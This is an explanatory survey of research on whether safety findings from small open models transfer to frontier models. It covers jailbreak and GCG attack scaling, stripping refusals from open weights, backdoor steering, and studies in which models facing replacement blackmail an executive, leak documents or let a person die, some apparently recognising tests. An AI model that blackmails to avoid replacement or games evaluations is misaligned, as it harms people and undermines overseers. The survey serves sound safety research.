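FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, described an early set of experiments on size and robustness in a 2024 post, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* The researchers used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data with the same procedure, and taught each model to classify texts, for example as spam or genuine email. They then added ten tokens to the end of each text to make the model give the wrong label. The strongest attack, GCG, used the model's gradients to choose the tokens.

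Among models without any defence, larger ones tended to be more robust, but the effect was weak. The random starting point of the fine-tuning, or the exact moment at which the original training stopped, could matter more than doubling the model's size and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. Developers usually release only one model of each size, so an irregularity in how robustness changes with size within a model family may be due to chance.

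*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) extended this work. It tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. To avoid mistaking ordinary errors for successful attacks, it counted only texts that a model had labelled correctly before the attack. On film reviews, the attack success rate against Pythia fell from almost 100% for the smallest model to less than 20% for the largest. On spam detection, one model was more vulnerable than another about one-fiftieth its size. Size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

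The trend became much clearer with adversarial training, in which the researchers attacked the models, added the successful attacks to the training data with the correct labels, and repeated this over several rounds. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach the same robustness, but they still needed more computing power overall because a large model uses more of it to process each example.

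In the 2024 experiments, larger models were also more resistant to attacks they had not trained on. After the models had trained on film reviews for ten rounds, a stronger version of GCG succeeded about half the time against the smaller models and less than 20% of the time against the larger ones. Training on random tokens alone made only the larger models more resistant to GCG. Testing adversarial training only on the smallest models would therefore have underestimated its benefit.

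Attacks succeeded more often as attackers used more computing power, and the increase was smooth both with and without adversarial training. Howe and colleagues calculated how much computing power an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. When the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep that success rate by less than doubling its own. Attackers had this advantage at every model size, but it shrank as models grew. Defenders might gain the advantage if the trend continued far enough, though no model in the study had reached that point.

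**Jailbreaks of chat models.** Howe and colleagues also attacked Qwen2.5 chat models with harmful questions, which these models, unlike the classifiers, must refuse. The larger models were consistently more robust. They suggest that larger models had learned more from their safety training. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* found the same trend in the Qwen2.5 family, up to 72 billion parameters.

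That study also found that the jailbreak raised the success rate against the smallest Qwen2.5 model by 59 points, from 11.8% to 70.8%, and raised it much less for large models. But the odds of success rose by a broadly similar factor across all twelve models, between 5.7 and 18.1. If a jailbreak multiplies the odds by ten, a model that answers 12% of plainly worded harmful requests will answer 58% of the disguised ones, while a model that answers 1% will answer 9%. A tester could therefore measure the factor on small models and apply it to the rate at which a large model answers plain requests, to estimate how often the jailbreak would work on the large model.

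The estimate would be rough, partly because those plain rates are so low. If the automated judge wrongly flagged more than about 1.8% of safe answers, all of the safest models' apparent failures on plain requests could be the judge's mistakes, and nobody could calculate the factor for those models.

The direction of a trend with model size may not carry over from one model family or test to another. *JailBound* (2026) optimised its prompts during the attack and found the highest success rates against medium-sized models in Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma. In *SSP-Bench*, the larger Gemma 3 models gave more unsafe answers than the smallest.

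### Why studies of released models disagree

*SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and six smaller models distilled from it, and found that larger reasoning models were safer. The share of safe answers to 310 harmful requests rose from 19.2% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55.3% at 70 billion and 84.7% for R1. The trend was weaker on 250 jailbreak prompts. The three smallest models all scored about 49%, and R1 scored 62.8%, below the 70-billion-parameter model's 67.2%.

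These seven models differ in more than size. DeepSeek built the six smaller ones from existing Qwen and Llama models, including two specialised in mathematics. The 70-billion-parameter version started from a chat model that had already received safety training, which may explain part of its high score.

Results for other models in the same study suggest that training matters a lot. QwQ and Sky-T1 both have 32 billion parameters, and different developers built them from the same Qwen2.5 chat model. QwQ answered 97.1% of the 310 requests safely, and Sky-T1 answered 51.4% safely. That gap of almost 46 points is larger than the 36-point gap between the 1.5- and 70-billion-parameter imitations of R1.

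Two other studies found no clear trend with size. *SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025) had an automated user hold 900 conversations with each of seven models. The smallest was the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 Mini, and the largest was presumably GPT-4o. A conversation counted as a failure if any of the model's replies was harmful. Llama 2 models were the safest but often refused requests, while Phi-3 and Mistral models did significantly worse. The study included at most two sizes per family, so it could compare developers much better than sizes.

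In *LLMs Lost in Translation*, Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison, testing about 40 models on 15,000 prompts in each of five languages. Among chat models, they found no clear relationship between size and safety, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was safer than some with 22 to 32 billion. Among models without chat training, safety increased more clearly with size. Many of the chat models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, which left little room for size to make a difference. Safety again varied widely between developers. On the English prompts, Llama 3 8B gave safe answers 97.8% of the time, compared with 68.8% for Cohere's Aya 23 model of the same size.

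These studies therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest. SAFECHAIN compared models across a 447-fold range of sizes on a test that most of them failed. The other two mostly compared models from different developers, and differences in safety training could easily hide a moderate effect of size.

Chance can also create or hide a trend in a small sample. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) initially found a strong negative correlation (−0.64) between two safety benchmarks across seven models. With 18 models, the correlation was near zero (+0.02). When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A study of seven models, such as SAGE, is therefore weak evidence for or against a trend.

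Scoring rules matter too. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks and scores how much of each task it completes, so an agent that tries to cause harm but fails gets a good safety score. Wang and colleagues ran it on several families, with these results (1 is safest):

| Family | Smaller models | Largest model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.89 (8B) | 0.78 (70B) |
| Amazon Nova | 0.76 (Lite) | 0.75 (Pro) |
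| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 (nano), 0.51 (mini) | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.31 (mini) | 0.47 |

Llama 3.1 8B had the best score of all 18 models, ahead of much more capable ones. This may be because it often refused, but it may also be because it couldn't complete the tasks. The larger OpenAI models were safer than the smaller ones, but Llama 3.1 70B was slightly less safe than Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.3 70B, a later version of the same size, scored only 0.39, so the change of version made more difference than the change from 8 to 70 billion parameters.

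### Blackmail below the frontier

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* placed models in a fictional company where they faced replacement, and reported blackmail rates of 79% to 96% for five leading models of 2025. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) ran the main scenario 100 times on each of seven smaller models and searched their written reasoning for words that showed they had considered using an executive's affair as leverage.

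| Model | Parameters | Blackmailed | Considered leverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 28% | 95% |
| Ministral | 8 billion | 18% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 4% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 3% | 29% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 0% | 23% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0% | 8% |

*Agentic Misalignment in Sub-Frontier Models*, a summary on Ugwuanyi's website, concludes that size does not predict the blackmail rate. The original post says more cautiously that blackmail generally increases with size and that training matters at least as much. The table fits this version better. Gemma's 28% blackmail rate is far above the 3% for a Llama model almost six times its size, so family clearly matters. But within the Qwen and Llama families, the larger model blackmailed slightly more often than the smaller one and considered leverage much more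 often. The within-family differences in blackmail could be due to chance, since zero cases in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The rise in Qwen's consideration of leverage, from 8% to 53%, is too large to be due to chance.

When Ugwuanyi told the models that all strategies were acceptable, including the use of personal information, Ministral's blackmail rate rose from 18% to 68% and Gemma's from 28% to 61%. Phi-4 blackmailed once in 100 runs, and the smaller Qwen and Llama models never did. The Llama model's answers became incoherent, so its lack of blackmail is not evidence of good behaviour.

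An instruction not to endanger human safety roughly halved the rates for Gemma and Ministral. Anthropic had found a similar proportional reduction in a frontier model, from 96% to 37%, and Ugwuanyi concluded that the instruction works equally well at any size. The follow-up, *From 8B to Frontier* (2026), tested 22 models and contradicts this conclusion. The same instruction reduced blackmail from 95% to 10% for DeepSeek V4 Flash but only from 99% to 85% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it had no real effect on DeepSeek Chat.

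The causes of blackmail also seem to differ between smaller and larger models. In the smaller models, blackmail almost disappeared unless the model faced both replacement and a conflict with the company's goals. DeepSeek Chat blackmailed in 24% of runs when it faced only replacement, and Anthropic had found that either pressure alone could be enough in frontier models. A study of only the smaller models would have missed the effect of a single pressure.

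The follow-up also shows that a trend from small models to frontier models may not hold for newer ones. A tester in 2025 could have extrapolated from blackmail rates of 0–28% for small models and 79–96% for leading ones, and expected blackmail to remain common as models improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 95%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 99%, fit that prediction, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never blackmailed, even when Ugwuanyi told them that nobody would review their actions. Anthropic has also reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Better safety training is a likely reason, though some of the newest models may have behaved well because they recognised the test.

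For a model of any size, a single scenario is a poor guide to other kinds of harm. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that never blackmailed anyone leaked confidential documents in 49% of runs of another scenario and let an executive die in 11% of runs of a third scenario.

### Safety scores and general capability

Parameter counts are unavailable for most closed models, but researchers can compare safety scores with general capability instead. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a method for this:

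1. Collect the models' scores on a set of capability benchmarks, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and put them all on a common scale.
2. Find the weighted average of these scores that captures the most variation between models. This is the first principal component, and it serves as each model's capability score.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the capability scores and the results of a safety benchmark. A value of +1 means that more capable models are always safer, and −1 means that they are always less safe.

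A single capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation between 22 chat models on the capability benchmarks. It was also closely related to training compute, with a correlation of 0.96. The safety benchmarks differed much more:

| Benchmark | Safer result | Correlation with capability (chat models) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | Rejecting common false beliefs | 0.83 |
| ETHICS | Judging moral situations correctly | 0.80 |
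| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Seeking less power in text games | 0.46 |
| HarmBench, direct requests | Refusing harmful requests | −0.37 to 0.24 |
| Sycophancy | Not telling users what they want to hear | −0.73 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.86 to −0.87 |

A strong correlation lets a tester predict the direction in which a small model's score will differ from a frontier model's. Small models will usually look worse than frontier models on TruthfulQA, and they will look safer on WMDP because they know less. The correlation does not give the size of the difference, so the tester would still need several models to estimate it.

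The fraud team's benchmark is most like HarmBench, where the correlations between capability and score are close to zero. A team that tested Gemma 4 12B therefore could not assume that Claude Opus 5.5 would refuse more often, or less often, just because it is more capable.

Safety training can also change how capability relates to safety scores. Among models without chat training, more capable ones did worse on direct HarmBench requests, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.54. On a test of refusing to help with cyberattacks, the correlation was −0.25 for these models and +0.55 for chat models. Trends in models without safety training, such as those that Held and colleagues trained, may therefore not hold for finished products.

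More recently, Wang and colleagues measured capability with two tests of knowledge and reasoning. They measured safety with fictional blackmail and leaking scenarios and with 50 forbidden requests in three published jailbreaks. Across 21 models from 2024 and 2025, capability correlated at −0.44 with safety in the scenarios and at +0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks. When newer models were added, for a total of about 40, the correlations were −0.16 and +0.34. Neither change was statistically clear, so the data do not show that the relationship has shifted. *PropensityBench* (2025) likewise found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a widely used ranking of chat models.

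Again, the developer mattered more consistently than capability did. Among models from the same developer, the correlations were sometimes positive and sometimes negative, averaging −0.14 for the scenarios and +0.26 for jailbreaks. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in the scenarios and more than half in resistance to jailbreaks. These shares are uncertain because the study had only a few models from each developer. But the results suggest that a small model from the same developer may be a better proxy for a frontier model than a more capable one from another company.

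### How far up the evidence goes

Some of these patterns are more promising for small-model testing than others, and researchers have checked them up to very different sizes.

| Property | Change with size or capability | Upper end of the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questionnaire answers that suggest scheming | Almost none | Experimental models trained with 10²⁰ operations |
| Robustness gained per example of adversarial training | Increases | At most 14 billion parameters |
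| Factor by which a jailbreak raises the odds of success | Roughly constant | 72 billion parameters, where sizes are public |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Often improves, but worsens in some families | 671 billion parameters |
| Knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | Increases | Models available in 2024 |
| Blackmail in a fictional company | Rises up to the 2025 frontier, then falls to almost zero for some developers | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |

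None of these trends has been measured on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, but outsiders could test some of them there. The fraud team could run its prompts on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and on GPT-6 Luna and Astra, for less than the cost of a week of an engineer's work. Two data points per model family, without parameter counts, would be too few to fit a curve but enough to check whether the direction seen in open-weight models still holds. Only the developers could extend the adversarial training experiments to their largest closed models.

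## Experiments that need access to the weights

A tester who has a model's weights can read and change its internal activity, retrain the model, and repeat a run exactly. An ordinary refusal test needs none of this, but a tester can't tell from answers alone why a model gave a harmful answer, or whether a model that refuses today would help after someone altered it.

### Reading activity, changing it and repeating a run

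As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every piece of text. These are its activations. The simplest kind of probe turns one such list into a score:

score = *w* · *A* + *b*

Here *A* is the list of activations, and *w* and *b* are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples. A score above zero might mean that the request is about fraud.

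Suppose Gemma 4 12B refuses a plain request for help with a scam email but helps when the request is framed as a scene in a novel. The model may have failed to recognize the request as fraud, or it may have recognized the fraud and helped anyway. The email looks the same in both cases. To help tell them apart, a team could train a probe on the model's activations to detect fraud in plainly worded requests, then run it on the disguised one. A high score would make the second explanation more likely, and the team would then look for why recognizing the fraud did not lead to a refusal.

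In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used probes on models that act through software tools, for example to filter job applicants. A model can refuse a harmful request in words and still make the harmful tool call in the same response. They recorded the activations just before the model began to write and trained the probes on them to predict whether a harmful call would follow. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on harmful and harmless responses, was 74% for Llama 3.1 8B and 85% for Ministral 3 8B, compared with 50% for guessing. The 97% for Qwen3.5 9B means little, because only two of its 2,560 validation responses were harmful and both came from closely related scenarios.

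A good probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes too:

*A*′ = *A* + *a* × *d*

The list *d* is a steering direction, and *a* sets how strongly to push along it, or against it if *a* is negative. Bonás and colleagues pushed against a direction associated with harmful calls while Llama 3.1 8B worked through 400 tasks in simulated environments. The share of unsafe runs fell from 59.5% to 41.5%. None of the study's interventions lowered accuracy on ordinary tool use by as much as three percentage points, so the models still worked.

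Exact repetition makes such comparisons cleaner. A model usually picks each word partly at random, so its results can vary between runs even when nothing has been altered. If ten of the fraud team's 200 answers would change label on a rerun by chance, the attack success rate would typically move by about 1.6 points. A tester who runs the model locally can fix the random seed, the starting number for those picks. With the same weights, seed, software and hardware, an unaltered copy should give the same answers again, so any difference comes from what the researcher altered. That difference may still be trivial, because changing one word can change the rest of an answer, so the team would still need many prompts.

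### What a model can do once its refusals are gone

An open-weight model's refusal rate applies only to the copy that the developer released, and people who want to misuse the model can retrain it first. Researchers can do the same to measure how the refusal rate changes.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared released models with copies whose safeguards they had removed. The team, from FAR.AI, tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. It multiplied two measurements:

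effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous questions that the model answers instead of refusing. Accuracy is multiplied by compliance to give each model a score, and the safety gap is the difference between the altered copy's score and the original's.

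In the Llama family, accuracy on biology rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly affected it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions, while copies with the safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. The product of accuracy and compliance therefore stayed below 0.05 for most originals, whatever their size, but grew with size among the altered copies. The gap between originals and altered copies also widened with size in the Qwen family.

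Testing only the released versions would have suggested that a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 405-billion-parameter one were about equally safe. That is reasonably accurate for ordinary use, but it doesn't reliably indicate what a determined attacker could get from them.

The product of compliance and accuracy probably understates how fast the gap grows. Each WMDP question has four options, so a model that only guessed would score about 25%. If the smallest and largest Llama models both complied 95% of the time after alteration, their products would be 0.52 and 0.81, a ratio of about 1.6. Rescaling accuracy so that guessing counts as zero would change the products to 0.38 and 0.76, a ratio of 2.

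Rescaling cannot fix all of the measure's weaknesses. It combines a model's knowledge, tested with harmless exam questions, with its willingness to answer dangerous ones, and a willing model may still give useless instructions. Some of the altered copies also answered harmless trivia questions noticeably worse than the originals. The study covers only two model families, and the team had to use a compressed version of the 405-billion-parameter model. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), a summary of the work, adds that the team's small datasets may not bring out everything a model can do.

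A small model is a bad proxy for a large one in a benchmark of what criminals could do with altered open-weight models, and it understates the risk. The cheap experiment is still worth doing on the models that criminals can run.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the 120-billion-parameter version to comply with unsafe requests and to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The biology training used specialist data and practice with a web browser. The cybersecurity training used hacking challenges in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not build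 such a model from scratch.

The comparison models were OpenAI's own o3, which was closed, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practical biology knowledge, multiple choice | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
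| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Lower | Higher |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |

The long-answer test shows why retraining matters. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, while the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. A tester with access only to the released model's answers could have measured how well it refuses, but not its ability to answer the questions.

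In cybersecurity, retraining made little difference. The original model never refused these tasks, and it failed mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Whether a worst-case test adds anything therefore depends on whether refusals were lowering the score.

OpenAI used the result in its release decision. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues also concluded that the release would add little to what existing open-weight models could do.

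This second conclusion is probably cautious in one respect, because OpenAI did not retrain the rival open-weight models. It therefore underestimated their worst case and may have overstated how much gpt-oss added. The absolute estimate could be too low, however, because the training sets were small and the tools simple. Wallace and colleagues also point out that small additions from a series of releases could add up to a large one.

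A finding that a model is below o3 would also be less reassuring now than it was in 2025. By February 2026, the small Qwen 3.5 Flash was within a few points of o3 on the ECI, although the ECI measures general capability rather than skill in biology.

Outsiders with enough money could repeat much of this work on gpt-oss, but not on o3. OpenAI's biology comparison used an internal version of o3 that was trained not to refuse and was unavailable to customers.

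### Carrying steering directions from small models to large ones

If a fix found inside a small model also worked inside a large one, researchers could do most of their white-box testing (tests that use a model's internals) on small models, which are cheaper to run. The proposal that laboratories publish small "analog" models depends heavily on fixes transferring in this way.

Part of its evidence comes from Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), one of whom also helped write the proposal. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, the experiment started with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model that had a backdoor, a hidden tendency to misbehave whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. A steering direction almost eliminated the misbehaviour. A small neural network then translated the direction for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where the rate of misbehaviour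 fell from nearly 100% to below 5%. Directions found in the larger models did about equally well.

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, used a simpler translation. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and related models often arrange these lists in a similar pattern. Lee and colleagues took 100,000 random tokens, found the matrix *M* that best converted one model's lists into the other's, and applied the same matrix to the steering direction:

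*d*(large) = *M* × *d*(small)

This method was used to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with directions from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The directions were for seven tendencies, including sycophancy and refusal. The test questions had two possible answers, so the test measured which answer the model favoured, not how it would act in a long task.

Upadhyay and colleagues write that token embeddings keep almost the same arrangement from 1 to 70 billion parameters, but the original study, by Lee and colleagues, found more mixed results. In the larger Llama models, the match appeared only in the output embeddings, not in the input embeddings. Similarity was low throughout the Gemma 2 family, which matters to a team that plans to work on Gemma, although later Gemma generations may differ.

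The newest experiment covers larger models and gives a more mixed result. Bonás and colleagues took directions from the three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters and carried them to larger relatives, using a translation fitted only on harmless requests. To compare the carried directions with ones found in the large models themselves, they measured how far each could raise the rate of harmful tool calls, in percentage points:

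| Large model | Direction carried from the small model | Direction found in the large model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3 14B | +3.6 | +7.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | +76.0 | +0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +27.5 | +76.8 |

The carried direction was far stronger in Qwen and far weaker in Llama. One possible reason for the Qwen result is that the large model misbehaved so rarely that its own responses provided few examples to learn from. If so, a small model can be useful because it fails more often.

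Reducing harm also worked unevenly. Pushing the other way lowered the rate by 7.7 points in Ministral and 35.2 in Llama, but the researchers found no usable setting for Qwen. The Llama figure ranged from 12.4 to 38.6 points depending on the automated judge. As a control, the researchers computed a direction from shuffled labels, which should have made it meaningless, but it raised Llama's rate by 46.5 points, more than the genuine carried direction did. Random directions had almost no effect, so the effect of the shuffled direction was systematic, but it may not have come from transferring a specific idea of harm.

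All these models are far from the frontier. The largest jump was about ninefold, from 8 to 70 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is 40 times as large as the 70-billion-parameter model. The gap between an analog and its parent could also be much wider than ninefold.

Even with better results, these translations would still require access to the internals of both models. An outsider who found a useful direction in Gemma could not install it in Claude Opus 5.5 or check whether it would work there. Anthropic could do both, but it can also search for directions in Opus directly.

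**Weak models as supervisors.** Upadhyay and colleagues cite another kind of transfer, in which a small model supplies the training labels for a large one. They say that labels from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, let GPT-4 recover over 90% of its performance on the MMLU, APPS and TruthfulQA benchmarks. This does not match the original paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023).

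Burns and colleagues used 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles and data on which ChatGPT answers people prefer. The supervisor was a small relative of GPT-4 with about GPT-2's ability, not GPT-2 itself. Their measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

The ceiling is the large model's performance when trained on correct labels. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap, and adding a training objective that rewarded confidence raised this to nearly 80%. Results on the preference data were poor, and no method worked consistently in every setting.

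The share of the gap that a student recovers can be much smaller than its score as a share of the ceiling. If the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling were 90%, a student that recovered 80% of the gap would score 84%, which is 93% of the ceiling. Whatever caused the discrepancy, the original offers encouraging evidence about training with flawed labels, but it does not show that a safety measure tested on a small model will work on a large one.

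### Carrying over a training method

Researchers can also develop a training method on a small model and then apply the whole procedure to a larger one. They do not have to map one model's internals onto the other's, though they must still be able to train both.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used teams of AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to develop mitigations. Each team worked on one of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents trained open-weight models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for around half an hour on one GPU, received the scores and tried again.

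For each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance to perfection that training had closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents had three to five benchmarks per failure and tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the distance closed on each. Closing 40% of the distance on one benchmark and 10% on another gives a geometric mean of 20%, but closing 50% on one and nothing on the other gives zero. This made it hard to do well by overfitting a single test. The evaluation also rejected methods that significantly damaged general ability.

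For every failure, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on the seven failures for which people submitted ideas, although the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing scores. Across all runs the agents produced 1,601 methods. A monitor flagged 2.4% of them for cheating, and none of those became a reported result. At half an hour each, the 1,601 methods took roughly 800 hours of processor time, and search on this scale is a strong reason to use small models.

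Three separate experiments bear on larger models:

- The researchers applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. Given the sizes of the original models, none of the larger ones can have had more than about 33 billion parameters.
- Other agents worked directly on open-weight models with 32 and 72 billion parameters for a week each. They reduced all ten failures together.
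- Agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

Only the first experiment tests transfer from a small model to a larger one, and it covers less than a fivefold difference in size. In the other two, the agents searched for solutions on the larger model itself. The Opus result is impressive, but it shows what a developer can do with its own unfinished model. Nobody outside Anthropic could have run that experiment without the company's help.

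The findings also concern failures that benchmarks can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on tasks that are hard to judge could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such tasks. They also did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training for other purposes, which a commercial model might well undergo.

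### Letting outsiders into closed models

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) notes that open weights allow more open research, but also let models spread irreversibly and be used without supervision. A developer unwilling to accept those risks could instead let selected outsiders examine a closed model under confidentiality terms.

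*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors should see non-public information in proportion to the scope of the audit, including model internals, training processes, records of decisions and interviews with staff. It defines four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, and the next is a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest, at which auditors take much less on trust, are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

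Findings can go out of date even with better access. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change.

METR's recent work at Anthropic is an example of the access outsiders can get. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was accelerating the company's research. The team saw performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

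METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, on the grounds that this material could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

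Readers therefore know how much is missing, which is better than not being told, but they cannot check the reasoning. Checking it matters because the evidence was ambiguous. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but Lorica reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the access revealed that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report, where it called an overall factor above two plausible. After reading the private version, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk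 Report* (2026) judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Reports based on company access can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that, apart from the omissions noted in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Reviewers with access can still reach an unfavourable verdict. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material and found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Independence still needs scrutiny, since METR also receives model access and tokens from the companies. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships.

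METR's autumn assessment was a study of a company's research, not a white-box test of a model, and few university teams could negotiate anything similar. The fraud team might still persuade an auditor or a developer to run its probe on Claude Opus 5.5 and report whether the model internally represents disguised requests as fraud, but outsiders could not repeat the run. If the team published the same experiment on Gemma 4 12B, with the weights, code and random seeds, outsiders could at least check the method.

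## Studies of whether the tests work on small and on frontier models

Repeating a run exactly is of little use if the benchmark does not measure safety. Most safety benchmarks assume that the model can follow a complicated request and that it behaves in the test as it would in normal use. The smallest models often cannot follow such requests, and frontier models increasingly detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently.

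### Unclear answers from small models

Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran five existing benchmarks on 26 open-weight models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters, for a total of 741,312 evaluations.

| Benchmark | Content | Prompts per model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SALAD-Bench | Many detailed categories of unsafe request | 21,318 |
| AIR-Bench | Requests that regulations or company policies forbid | 5,694 |
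| BBQ | Multiple-choice questions that test for social bias | 1,000 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests used to attack models | 400 |
| Simple Safety Tests | Short, obviously unsafe requests | 100 |

BBQ's questions have correct answers, so its score is accuracy. On the other four benchmarks, each answer received a 0 if it was harmful, a 1 if it was safe and a 0.5 if it was unclear, and the model's score was the average.

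An incoherent answer gets 0.5 because neither of the other labels fits. Suppose the fraud team asks GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, for an email that poses as a bank, and it writes a few loosely connected sentences about banking. The model has neither helped the fraudster (0) nor refused (1), so 0.5 is correct. But the team can't infer from that label what the model would do if it understood the request, and the average counts the answer as half a refusal.

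GPT-4o judged 55% of the answers on HarmBench unclear, compared with 6% on Simple Safety Tests. These figures cover the 16 models that two judges scored, but the HarmBench average for all 26 models is about the same. Individual models ranged from 10% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to 92% for a model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model reasons at length before it answers, so the 512-token limit on each response may have cut it off before it reached its answer.

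Shaik and colleagues trained classifiers that used properties of the text, such as its length and fluency, to predict which answers were unclear. The best ones had a balanced accuracy of 77% on AIR-Bench and 79% on HarmBench, compared with 50% for guessing, and did slightly better on models they had not seen in training. The scores therefore partly measure whether a model writes well enough for anyone to judge its answers.

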